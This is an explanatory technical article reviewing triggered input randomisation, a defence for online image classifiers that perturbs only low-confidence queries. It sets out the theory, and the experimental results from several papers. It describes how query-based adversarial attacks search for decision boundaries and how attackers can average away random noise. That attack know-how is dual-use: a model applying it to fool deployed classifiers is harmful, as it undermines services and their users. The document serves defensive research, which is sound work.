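# Triggered input randomisation: defending deployed classifiers by perturbing only suspicious queries

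## What triggered randomisation is and the argument for it

Triggered input randomisation protects a machine-learning classifier that strangers can query. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Anyone who can send it enough inputs can use the answers to find small changes to an input that make the classifier mislabel it. The defence tests each incoming query and, if the query looks suspicious, alters the input slightly and at random before the classifier answers. It leaves all other queries unchanged. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

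### An attack on an online classifier

Suppose a company offers an image classifier online: a user uploads a picture and gets back a label. An attacker has a photograph of a cat, which the service labels correctly, and wants a picture that people would still take for that cat but that the service calls something else. The attacker also has a photograph of a bird. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, use such a pair to illustrate the usual opening move, which is to blend the two pictures:

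$$x = (1-k)\,x_t + k\,x_0$$

$x_0$ is the cat, $x_t$ is the bird, and $k$ is the share of cat in the blend. The service returns "bird" at $k=0$ and "cat" at $k=1$, so the label flips somewhere in between. The attacker first sends the equal blend. If the service returns "cat", the attacker searches for the flip between that blend and the bird, and otherwise between that blend and the cat. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of the distance between the two photographs.

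The blend at that point is still a visible mixture, so it is only a starting point. The attacker next sends many slightly altered copies, notes which ones change the label, and uses those changes to estimate a direction in which to move. After a step in that direction, a new blend with the cat is closer to the original photograph. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) repeats this cycle of estimating a direction, choosing a step length and running the halving search again. The earlier Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, is cruder. It takes random steps along the boundary where the label flips and keeps any that bring the picture closer to the original while the label stays wrong.

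Brendel and his co-authors tried the attack on two commercial models from Clarifai, one that recognised over 500 brands and one that recognised over 10,000 celebrities. The attack used only the name the service returned. These models were harder to fool than standard research models. Some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise, but most were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

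Such a search produces an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, usually imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Probing means sending a classifier many chosen queries to learn from its answers how to fool or copy it. The classifier computes a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest one. That probability is its confidence in the input. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, and the halving search finds a point on it.

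### What different attackers see

The attacker in this story sees only labels, which makes the attack decision-based. Many services return more. In a score-based attack the attacker also sees the class probabilities and can follow the margin

$$L(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x),$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $j$ and $y$ is the correct class. A positive margin means a correct answer. The attacker changes the picture a little, queries again, keeps the change if the margin shrank, and goes on until it drops below zero. Every query shows whether things are getting warmer or colder, even while the label stays the same.

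That extra information greatly reduces the number of queries an attacker needs. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, say that a strong score-based attack needs dozens of queries per adversarial example, while decision-based attacks need thousands. The Boundary Attack, which is decision-based, used about 1.2 million predictions per image when Brendel and colleagues ran it to convergence on one standard network, although far fewer were enough to produce a change that people would hardly notice. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, therefore treat score-based attacks as the more serious risk for services that have to return probabilities.

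In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the adversarial example on a surrogate model that they fully control, then sends the finished picture to the target. This works to the extent that different models make the same mistakes. The attacker needs similar training data or some knowledge of the target's design, but may need no answers from the target. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) also describes a mixed case, in which attackers first query the target extensively to collect labels for training the surrogate.

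### How researchers keep score

Whether an attack has succeeded depends on two limits. The distortion limit $\varepsilon$ caps how far the altered picture $x'$ may lie from the original:

$$\|x' - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The distance is usually either Euclidean ($p=2$) or the largest change to any single pixel value ($p=\infty$). Without a limit on it, a decision-based attack would count as successful every time against an undefended classifier, because it starts from a picture that already has the wrong label, as Aithal and Li (2022) note in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. The attacker also has a query budget, which is the maximum number of queries per input. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, Zimmer and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries and a Euclidean distance of 3.

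The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker succeeds within both limits. Robust accuracy is one minus that share. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier gets right, and it is what most users care about.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the classifier. Zimmer and colleagues also tested a model for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. With no defence, its robust accuracy was 97% against the attack from *PopSkipJump* (2021), which targets classifiers whose answers vary at random, and 61% against SurFree, another decision-based attack. They measured both figures on samples of 100 pictures. A high figure may only mean that the attack works poorly on that model, so a defended classifier should always be compared with the undefended one under the same attack.

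### The random perturbations and their origin

The perturbations are simple. Gaussian noise shifts each pixel value by a separate random amount, drawn from a bell curve whose width the defender chooses. Random resizing and padding changes the size of the picture and places it at random inside a slightly larger frame. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, enlarge a picture 299 pixels square to a random size of at most 330 pixels square and place it at random in a frame 331 pixels square, which allows 12,528 outcomes. On 5,000 pictures that all their networks had classified correctly, the networks still got between 97.3% and 99.3% right after this treatment. Random cropping cuts a window out of the picture at a random place and scales it back up to full size.

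Experiments often include JPEG compression alongside these. It also disturbs fine pixel patterns, but it is deterministic, so the same picture always produces the same output. Zimmer and colleagues included it because the SurFree attack relies on consistent answers, and random defences beat SurFree too easily to make an interesting test. Their JPEG results are therefore evidence about triggering a defence, not about randomness.

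Input randomisation at prediction time goes back to two papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, one by Xie and colleagues and the other *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, by Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017). The second paper tested random cropping and rescaling alongside JPEG compression. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) soon circumvented that paper's transformations, using attacks that assume access to the model's internals. Outsiders who query an online service lack that access. To defend against such outsiders, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) returned to input randomisation in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, adding Gaussian noise to every query.

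### The triggered classifier

Qin and colleagues perturb everything because, as they see it, a defender can hardly tell whether a query is normal or malicious. Triggered randomisation is a bet that some signal separates the two well enough to be useful. Write $f$ for the ordinary classifier, $R$ for a random perturbation, and $T$ for the trigger, the test that decides whether an input counts as suspicious. The defended classifier is then

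$$F(x) = \begin{cases} f(R(x)) & \text{if } T(x) = 1,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The trigger may depend on the input itself, the classifier's response to it, or a record of earlier queries. Zimmer and colleagues use the classifier's confidence, setting $T(x)=1$ whenever it falls below a threshold $\tau$. The defence never acts at $\tau=0$ and acts on practically every input at $\tau=1$, so raising $\tau$ moves it from no defence towards always-on randomisation, which perturbs every input without a trigger.

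The natural alternative is to randomise every input, but this reduces accuracy for all users. On CIFAR-10, Zimmer and colleagues found that adding fairly strong Gaussian noise to all inputs raised robust accuracy against the PopSkipJump attack from 47% to 60% but lowered clean accuracy from 95% to 65%. Few operators would accept that tradeoff. A trigger is meant to provide some of the protection while avoiding most of the loss in accuracy.

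A defence could also refuse the queries that set off its trigger. Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to detect and reject queries that closely resemble earlier ones. The attacker then learns only that the query was refused, but a false alarm leaves an honest user without an answer. Under triggered randomisation, that user still gets an answer, often the right one.

The last related approach adds noise to the outputs. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) separates defences that change the input before prediction from those that change the scores after it. Aithal and Li's Boundary Defense has the same low-confidence trigger as Zimmer's method but adds noise to the scores. Other output defences alter the probabilities without changing the predicted label, so they never cause users to get a wrong label. But they don't hinder decision-based attackers, who use only the label, and Dashtbani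 and colleagues say that their random rescaling of scores does not help against them. Perturbing the input can change the label, so it may disrupt every kind of probing, but it can also give ordinary users a worse answer.

### Three premises

The case for triggered randomisation needs three things to be true:

1. Probing must send inputs that set off the trigger.
2. Ordinary inputs seldom set it off.
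3. Randomising the answers to those inputs removes what the attacker needs.

The cat-and-bird attack shows why the first is plausible. An attacker who sees only labels learns from where the labels change. Small variations on a picture deep inside "bird" territory all come back "bird", and as Aithal and Li observe, a constant answer is useless for finding a direction. So the attacker has to work at the decision boundary, where the two leading classes tie. Neither can hold more than half of the probability, so a confidence trigger can flag queries there. The distortion limit also exposes the attacker. An adversarial example must end up very near the original picture, so the search for one tends to produce long runs of near-duplicates, which a trigger that stores past queries can look for.

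The premise is weaker for score-based attacks. An attacker who can see the margin shrink learns something from every query, including those where the classifier's confidence is still fairly high. Zimmer and colleagues expect their method to work best against decision-based attacks, because attackers without scores have more trouble avoiding low-confidence regions.

The second premise is about cost, and a little arithmetic shows how it works. The trigger rate is the share of a given kind of input that sets off the trigger. If $b$ is the trigger rate on ordinary inputs, and the classifier's accuracy on the ones that set it off is $a$ without the perturbation and $a_R$ with it, then

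$$\text{loss of clean accuracy} = b\,(a - a_R).$$

If the trigger fires on one ordinary picture in twenty and the perturbation lowers accuracy on those pictures by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by one point. A perturbation that would do too much damage if applied to every picture can therefore be tolerable when applied to a twentieth of them. The loss may be smaller still when low confidence is the trigger, since the classifier is often wrong about such inputs even without the perturbation.

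As for the third premise, the halving search is fragile because it discards half of the remaining stretch after every answer and never goes back. One wrong label near the boundary can make it discard the half that contains the flip, so that every later query searches the wrong half. Score-based attacks suffer similarly when noise in the scores swamps the small differences they try to measure. But a random answer still carries some information. An attacker who suspects randomness can repeat a query and average the replies, which Javeri and colleagues name as a basic weakness of random defences. The attack in *PopSkipJump* adjusts its number of queries at every step to maintain the quality of its search under noise. The effect of randomisation may therefore be better described as increasing the number of queries needed to get the same information, and whether that is enough depends on how many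 queries the attacker can make.

The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If attackers can probe the classifier without setting off the trigger, ordinary users are unharmed but the classifier is exposed. If the trigger fires on much ordinary traffic, the defence becomes more like always-on randomisation, with the same drawbacks. And if attackers can average the randomness away with an amount of effort they find acceptable, even a perfect trigger only slows them down.

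Later sections test each premise against the experimental evidence. Transfer attacks challenge the first premise most plainly. The attacker does all the searching on a surrogate model, then sends the target a single finished image. That image has no near-duplicates in the target's records, and the target may misclassify it with high confidence.

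## How random noise disrupts an attacker's search

The defences in this section add fresh Gaussian noise to every query, because the effect of random answers on an attacker's search is easiest to study without a trigger. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of 0.02 typically shifts a pixel by about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

### Reading a direction from two answers

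A score-based attacker wants to lower the margin $L(x)$, the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival. Someone with access to the model's internals could compute the gradient, the direction in which the margin rises fastest, and move the opposite way. An outsider has to estimate it:

1. Query the current picture $x$ and note the margin.
2. Pick a random direction $u$, which is a list of random numbers, one per pixel value. Move a small step $\mu$ that way and query again.
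3. Subtract the first margin from the second and divide by $\mu$. This gives the slope along $u$.

Multiplying the slope by the direction gives the estimate:

$$g(x) = \frac{L(x+\mu u) - L(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

One estimate is poor because it measures the slope along a single direction out of thousands. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attack called ZOO, which estimates the slope for one pixel value at a time, using two queries for each. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a complete gradient would take 6,144 queries. ZOO avoids most of those queries by estimating only some of the slopes at each step. The NES (natural evolution strategies) attack moves all the pixels at once along random directions and averages the results. Dashtbani and colleagues ran it with 30 estimates per step on CIFAR-10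 and 60 on ImageNet.

Other attackers skip the slope altogether. In random search, the attacker proposes a change, computes

$$h(x) = L(x+\mu u) - L(x),$$

and keeps the change if $h(x)$ is negative. Only the sign matters. The Square attack, one of the strongest score-based attacks, works this way, and its proposals are square patches at random positions in the picture.

Both methods depend on a difference between two answers, and the difference is usually small because the step is small.

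### Adding noise to both answers

When the defender adds noise of size $\nu$ to each query, the attacker sees

$$h_\nu(x) = L(x+\mu u+\nu v_1) - L(x+\nu v_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are separate random draws. The two pictures that the classifier actually evaluates may lie much further apart than the attacker intended. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, give an example with a single number as the input. An attacker wants to compare the answers at 1.000 and 1.001. The noise happens to be +0.08 for the first query and −0.03 for the second, so the classifier evaluates 1.080 and 0.971. The attacker meant to move slightly to the right but has measured the effect of a much larger move to the left.

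A small calculation shows how often this leads to a wrong decision. Suppose a step would lower the margin by 0.01, and the noise gives each answer a random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The errors are independent, so the error in the difference has a standard deviation of $0.03\sqrt{2} \approx 0.042$, over four times the drop that the attacker is trying to detect. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of seeing a rise instead of a fall is

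$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.01}{0.042}\right) \approx 0.41,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without noise the attacker would never make this mistake. With it, the attacker does only a little better than tossing a coin.

An attacker who can judge steps only slightly better than chance still makes progress. Suppose half of all proposed steps lower the margin by 0.01 and the other half raise it by 0.01. Without noise, the attacker keeps only the steps that lower the margin, which reduces it by an average of 0.005 per proposal. With noise, the attacker keeps 59% of those steps and 41% of the ones that raise the margin, so the average reduction is about 0.0009 and the search moves at less than a fifth of its original speed.

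These numbers are realistic for input noise of 0.01. Byun and colleagues added such noise 100 times to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and found that the standard deviation of the margin averaged 0.04. Dashtbani and colleagues measured how far the whole list of class probabilities moved and found an average distance of 0.033. The effect varied greatly between images, with distances ranging from about a millionth to 1.35, which is close to the largest possible.

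### The ratio of noise to step size

An attacker can respond by taking larger steps. If the step in the example lowered the margin by 0.1 instead of 0.01, the chance of misreading the sign would fall from 41% to about 1%. The disruption therefore depends on the size of the noise relative to the step. Qin and colleagues built their analysis of always-on noise, which they call Random Noise Defense, around this ratio, $\alpha = \nu/\mu$.

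Their first theorem concerns attackers who estimate gradients. It assumes that the margin has a maximum steepness, so that a small change in the picture can change it only by a limited amount. After $Q+1$ steps,

$$\frac{1}{Q+1}\sum_{t=0}^{Q}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_{\mu,\nu}(x_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{C\,\gamma(\alpha)}{\sqrt{Q+1}}, \qquad \gamma(\alpha) = \alpha + 0.707.$$

$L_{\mu,\nu}$ is the margin averaged over the attacker's and the defender's random draws. The left side measures the average steepness of this margin at the points the attacker visits. A small value means the search has settled somewhere. $C$ collects everything that does not depend on the ratio, including the number of pixel values and the distortion limit.

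To push the right side down to some target $\delta$, the attacker needs $Q+1 = C^2\gamma(\alpha)^2/\delta^2$ steps. The bound on queries therefore grows with the square of $\gamma$:

- With no noise, $\gamma^2 = 0.707^2 = 0.5$.
- At a ratio of 1, $\gamma^2 = 1.707^2 \approx 2.9$, which is 5.8 times as much.
- At a ratio of 5, $\gamma^2 = 5.707^2 \approx 32.6$, which is 65 times as much.

Qin and colleagues conclude that the defender should use more noise than the attacker's step size, and that attackers then need many more queries.

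### Why the theorem does not prove that the defence works

The conclusion does not follow from the theorem. The theorem guarantees that an attacker will have converged after a certain number of steps. Noise increases that number, but the attacker may still converge long before reaching it. Proving that noise protects the classifier would require a lower bound, meaning a number of queries below which no attacker can succeed. *Supplementary Materials of Random Noise Defense against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021), which contains the proof, does call the figure a "lower bound" on the expected number of queries, but the main paper calls it an upper bound. The derivation supports only the main paper's wording, because it shows that this many queries are enough.

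The bound is also very loose. It contains the cube of the number of pixel values, which is about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$ for a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture. Yet in tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, NES fooled an undefended ImageNet model on 99% of pictures, with about 1,400 queries per success. Other constants in the bound may be small enough to offset some of this, but the bound is not a forecast of how many queries an attack will need. Convergence also only means reaching a point where the margin is flat, which need not be an adversarial example.

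The supplement's measurements of NES attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a budget of 10,000 queries, allow a direct comparison. The third column below gives the factor by which the theorem's bound grows, and the last column includes only successful attacks.

| Attacker's step and defender's noise | Ratio | Growth of the bound | Attacks that failed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 267 |
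| 0.01 and 0.01 | 1 | 5.8 | 0% | 399 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 2 | 15 | 6% | 693 |
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 10 | 229 | 44% | 1,506 |
| 0.001 and 0.02 | 20 | 858 | 48% | 1,448 |
| 0.0001 and 0.01 | 100 | 20,284 | 62% | 1,602 |
| 0.0001 and 0.02 | 200 | 80,567 | 69% | 1,660 |

The failure rate rises with the ratio, as Qin and colleagues predicted, but much more slowly than the bound. At a ratio of 1, the noise stopped none of the attacks. At a ratio of 10, more than half still succeeded, although a 229-fold increase would have put the typical attack far beyond its budget.

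Qin and colleagues' theorem for random search has the same weakness. It caps the chance of a misread sign at $2K\nu\sqrt{d}/|h(x)|$, where $K$ is the maximum steepness and $d$ is the number of pixel values. They approximate $|h(x)|$ as $K\mu\|u\|$, and a Gaussian direction has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$, so the cap is roughly $2\nu/\mu$. Once the noise exceeds half the step size, the cap is above 1, so the theorem gives no information in the range that the defender cares about.

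A later analysis by Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, is more informative because it describes the chance of a wrong decision itself. It treats the margin as a straight slope near the current picture and the attacker's directions as Gaussian. For noise on the input, the chance of misreading the sign then works out at

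$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\alpha\right).$$

The chance of misreading a sign is 30% at a ratio of 1 and 46% at a ratio of 5, and it can never exceed 50%. The formula helps to explain the table. At a ratio of 1, the attacker still reads most signs correctly, and NES averages many readings before it moves. Above a ratio of about 20, extra noise changes little because the readings are already close to random.

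The same straight-slope assumption gives some support to the idea that the number of queries an attacker needs grows with the square of the ratio. The noise multiplies the variance of each slope measurement by about $1 + 2\alpha^2$, so an attacker who wants an equally accurate gradient must average over that many times as many directions. This is about 3 times as many at a ratio of 1 and 51 times as many at a ratio of 5, though attackers can often manage with a less accurate gradient.

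Attackers can't keep increasing the step size either, because a large step measures the average slope over a long stretch, which may differ from the slope at the current picture. On an undefended ImageNet model, Qin and colleagues found that raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of the NES attack from 5.1% to 22.8%. The attacker's best step against noise is therefore around 0.01, and a defender who wants a high ratio of noise to step size has to use noise well above 0.01.

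### Attackers who see only labels

Decision-based attackers see only the predicted label, not the scores, so they are harder to mislead with noise. Any noise alters the scores, but it changes the label only if it moves the image across the decision boundary.

Khan and colleagues calculated the chance that noise added directly to the scores flips the label, but their printed formula divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation. With the correction, noise of 0.03 on each score reverses the order of two classes about 32% of the time if their scores are 0.02 apart, and practically never if they are 0.9 apart. For a picture at a given distance from the boundary, it therefore takes more noise to disturb a decision-based attacker than a score-based one.

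Most decision-based attacks, however, work at the boundary, as in the cat-and-bird example, where very little noise can change the label. Byun and colleagues counted label flips while four such attacks ran on CIFAR-10. Noise of 0.01 changed the label on about 25% of the attackers' queries but only 2% of clean images. At the 25% rate, four consecutive queries near the boundary would all return the right label only about a third of the time, and one wrong label can ruin a halving search. Noise of 0.01 reduced HopSkipJump's success rate, with 10,000 queries per image, from 89% to 23%, while noise of 0.001 reduced it only to 82%.

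These counts are encouraging for triggered randomisation because they show that noise near the boundary disrupts attackers much more than it affects ordinary users. They also show that always-on noise is already somewhat selective, so a trigger has to be more selective than that.

Some label-only attacks tolerate noise much better than others. In tests by Qin and colleagues on another CIFAR-10 model, noise of 0.01 raised the failure rate of HopSkipJump from almost nothing to 59% and that of Sign-OPT from 3% to 93%. Both attacks estimate gradients from labels. RayS, which compares directions by their distance to the boundary, failed on only 6% of images, and on 21% when they doubled the noise. The way RayS compares directions may explain its resilience. Before measuring a new direction precisely, it checks whether moving the current best distance in that direction changes the label. According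 to the analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, noise can reverse this check only if the new direction is about as good as the current one. When the new direction is clearly better or worse, the tested picture lies far from the boundary, so its label is reliable.

Small noise also does little against PopSkipJump, an attack that adapts to unreliable labels. Zimmer and colleagues report that keeping robust accuracy above 70% against this attack on CIFAR-10 requires noise of 0.05, but preserving clean accuracy requires noise below 0.02.

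### Noise inside the network

The defender can also add the noise to the outputs of the network's hidden layers, which Nguyen and colleagues call randomised feature defence. This can work better than adding noise to the pixels when the margin is more sensitive to changes in a hidden layer than to changes in the pixels. They found that this relative sensitivity grows as a picture moves towards an adversarial example, so the same noise confuses the attacker more as the attack proceeds.

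For a fair comparison, both kinds of noise were tuned to reduce clean accuracy by the same amount. On a VGG19 model for ImageNet, where each reduced clean accuracy by about two points, robust accuracy against the Square attack was 17.8% with noise on the input and 22.2% with noise in the hidden layers. The gap was larger for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy against SignHunter, another random-search attack, was 21.8% with input noise and 42.4% with hidden noise. Against NES, however, input noise did better on several models.

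Dashtbani and colleagues later tested both defences independently and got mixed results. On the CIFAR-10 network ResNet-18, hidden noise lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and input noise of 0.02 lowered it by 3.4. The Square attack succeeded 71% of the time against hidden noise and 79% against input noise. On VGG-16, another CIFAR-10 network, the two defences gave almost equal protection, but hidden noise lowered accuracy by 3.0 points and input noise by only 0.5. The researchers had to search for a suitable noise level separately for each network.

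### Always-on noise in the 2026 tests

The same experiments are the most recent broad test of plain input noise. Dashtbani and colleagues attacked 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with up to 10,000 queries per image and a change of at most 0.05 to any pixel value. The table gives attack success rates for one network on each dataset. Bandit and ZO-signSGD, like NES, estimate gradients.

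| Network and noise | Accuracy lost (points) | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter | ZO-signSGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | – | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 0.78 | 96% | 47% | 90% | 74% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.02 | 3.44 | 88% | 55% | 79% | 60% | 76% |
| ImageNet, none | – | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| ImageNet, 0.01 | 0.9 | 97% | 53% | 86% | 64% | 77% |
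| ImageNet, 0.02 | 2.1 | 84% | 53% | 75% | 52% | 68% |

On ResNet-18, the CIFAR-10 network, the stronger noise lowered accuracy by 3.44 points, and the Square attack still succeeded on 79% of images. Noise of 0.01 lowered accuracy only slightly but hardly affected the NES attack.

The step-size argument explains much of this. The Square attack changes whole patches at once, which produces large differences in the scores. The supplement by Qin and colleagues supports this explanation. Against noise of 0.02 on a CIFAR-10 model, the attack failed on 21.5% of images when it used small squares and 10.5% when it used large ones. The distortion limit matters for the same reason. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled it to 0.1, the Square attack succeeded despite noise of 0.02 on 98% of CIFAR-10 images. An attack that can change only about ten pixels, but can change them drastically, succeeded on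 97%. But under a tight Euclidean limit of 1, the same noise cut the Square attack's success from 98% to 35%.

Bandit unexpectedly did better against the stronger noise on CIFAR-10. One possible reason is that noise sometimes produces a wrong label by itself, which may be counted as a successful attack. Byun and colleagues saw something similar with an attack that combines queries with surrogate models, on a classifier also trained to resist adversarial examples. The attack's success rate against the noise dropped from 42% to 16% when they excluded images the classifier had got wrong from the start.

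Byun and colleagues report much more favourable results for input noise overall than Dashtbani and colleagues. In their ImageNet tests, noise of 0.01 cut the average success rate of six attacks from 88% to 10%. The two groups' tests of the Bandit attack are similar enough to compare, since both used noise of 0.01 and a Euclidean limit of 5 on a ResNet-50 network. Bandit succeeded on 16% of images for Byun and colleagues but 74% for Dashtbani and colleagues, who allowed only half as many queries. The difference is probably due to how each group configured the attack. The less favourable figures are the safer guide for a defender, because Qin and colleagues had already warned that earlier work overestimated the protection from small noise by overlooking attackers who take larger steps.

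Noise may stop some searches entirely, at least when the attacker makes no allowance for it. Dashtbani and colleagues varied the query budget and found that, with noise of 0.02, the success rate was 65% after 1,000 queries and 74% after 10,000. If the noise had only made each query less informative, a tenfold budget should have restored more of the success rate lost to noise, so some searches evidently get stuck. This could happen when an attacker keeps the lowest margin seen so far and accepts only steps that beat it, since one misleadingly low answer can then make the attacker reject real improvements. Repeating queries and averaging the answers would help such an attacker.

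Defenders could use stronger noise, but it lowers accuracy. Training the classifier on noisy pictures reduces this loss. Qin and colleagues did this with a CIFAR-10 model and could then use noise of 0.05 while keeping 92.4% clean accuracy, compared with 96.6% for the undefended model. The NES attack failed 52% of the time, up from 5% with noise of 0.02 and no extra training. But the Square attack failed only 38% of the time, and the operator has to retrain the model and still loses about four percentage points of accuracy.

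A trigger also makes stronger noise practical, and it needs no retraining. Weak noise mostly changes the labels of ordinary pictures already near the decision boundary, and a low-confidence trigger would still perturb those, so it would prevent little accuracy loss at a noise level of 0.01. It should prevent more at 0.05 or above, where always-on noise also makes the classifier mislabel pictures it would otherwise have recognised with confidence.

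## Low confidence as the trigger

A classifier computes its confidence every time it answers, so a confidence trigger needs no second model or record of earlier queries. Two published defences use this kind of trigger. Zimmer and colleagues perturb the input when confidence is low, while Aithal and Li add noise to the scores instead.

### Putting confidence on a common scale

A threshold of 0.8 does not mean the same thing for every network, because many recent networks report more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Zimmer and colleagues correct this with temperature scaling. A network first produces a raw score for each class, called a logit and written $z_j$, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number $T$ before the conversion:

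$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence without changing which class is most probable. For two classes with logits 4 apart, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 98% to 88%. To choose $T$, the researchers group predictions by confidence and minimise the average gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. After a good correction, about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are right.

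The defence also works without temperature scaling, but the best threshold changes. With two classes and $T=2$, a threshold of 0.8 after scaling selects the same pictures as a threshold of about 0.94 before scaling.

Ordinary pictures tend to lie above the threshold because training keeps raising a network's confidence long after it has the right label. The usual training penalty is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability given to the correct class. The penalty keeps falling as this probability rises, from 0.69 at 0.5 to 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99, and it reaches zero only at 1. Strictly, this argument applies only to the training pictures, but new pictures of the same kind usually behave similarly. On CIFAR-10, 90% of the correctly classified test pictures had a confidence above 0.9.

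### Why the search meets low confidence

Zimmer and colleagues also offer a proof that attackers have to enter the low-confidence region. It concerns the halving search between a cat and a bird, where $k$ is the share of cat in the blend:

1. As $k$ grows, the probability of "cat" rises along an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, and the probability of "bird" falls along another.
2. All the other classes together hold a small probability $\rho$, so "cat" and "bird" share $1-\rho$.
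3. The two curves cross at some value of $k$. Both classes have the probability $(1-\rho)/2$ there, which is at most one half.

The proof assumes sigmoid curves and a shared boundary between the two classes. The second assumption sometimes fails, as in the researchers' examples of blends that pass through a third class between one picture and the other.

But neither assumption is necessary. The two leading classes have equal confidence at any decision boundary, so neither can exceed one half there, regardless of the shape of the curves or which two classes meet.

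The more serious limitation is that the proof covers only the crossing point. The proposition as stated says that confidence is at most one half "during" the search, but the first few blends may be far from the crossing and have high confidence. To disrupt the search, the trigger has to fire on a whole strip around the crossing. The sigmoid model gives the width of that strip. With only two classes in play, confidence is below the threshold $\tau$ within a distance

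$$w = \frac{1}{4s}\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

of the crossing, where $s$ is the steepness of the curves. Suppose $s=10$, which means that the probability of "cat" climbs from 20% to 80% over about 7% of the path. With a threshold of 0.8, the strip then extends 0.035 on each side of the crossing. The fifth query of a halving search is never more than 1/32, or 0.031, from the flip, so that query and all later ones set off the trigger.

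At a threshold of 0.5, the width is zero. A trigger set at 0.5 or lower would not fire when two classes split all the probability between them. It could fire only where other classes also hold a substantial share, which is more likely with 1,000 classes than with ten.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* gives some independent evidence that randomness near the boundary disrupts the halving search. In a test against region-based classification, a defence that adds randomness at prediction time, the attack's convergence became unstable because the search had trouble locating the boundary. But the attack was only slightly slower than on ordinary models.

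### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

Zimmer and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has the same picture format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The undefended classifiers had clean accuracies of 95%, 81% and 60%, in that order. They used PopSkipJump against the classifiers defended with Gaussian noise or random cropping, and SurFree against those defended with JPEG compression. Both attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. The attackers had 20,000 queries per picture and a Euclidean distance limit of 3 on the two CIFAR datasets, and 40,000 queries and a limit of 21 on ImageNet.

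The researchers measured clean accuracy on the full test sets and robust accuracy on 100 pictures that the undefended classifier had labelled correctly. For noise of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, the results against PopSkipJump were:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defence) | 95% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% |
| 0.6 | 94% | 49% |
| 0.7 | 94% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 54% |
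| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 71% |
| 1 (always on) | 82% | 71% |

Adding noise to every query raises robust accuracy by 24 points and lowers clean accuracy by 13. Adding it only when the classifier's confidence is below 0.8 raises robust accuracy by 12 points and lowers clean accuracy by one.

That is a good trade-off if the figures are reliable, but a result from 100 images has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. For example, the published results list the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier under PopSkipJump twice, as the baseline for noise and as the baseline for cropping. Its robust accuracy is 47% in one place and 41% in the other.

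The figures in the table also vary erratically, rising by 12 points between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 and falling by five at 0.9. Averaging over all six noise levels tested removes some of this variation and gives a robust accuracy of 46% to 47% for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5, and 50% to 53% for thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9. So the trigger does seem to help once the threshold is above one half, as the strip formula predicts, but the average gain is four or five points rather than 12. A well-chosen noise level may do better than the average, but we cannot tell from these data by how much.

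Picking the best settings after seeing the results makes the method look better still. Zimmer and colleagues tried 11 thresholds with each of the six noise levels. Of these triggered settings, 38 kept clean accuracy at 94% or more, and the best of them had a robust accuracy of 62%. Only two always-on settings kept as much clean accuracy, and the better one, with noise of 0.02, had a robust accuracy of 53%, which gives the nine-point improvement that the researchers report. But if all 38 triggered settings had a true robust accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 61% on average by luck.

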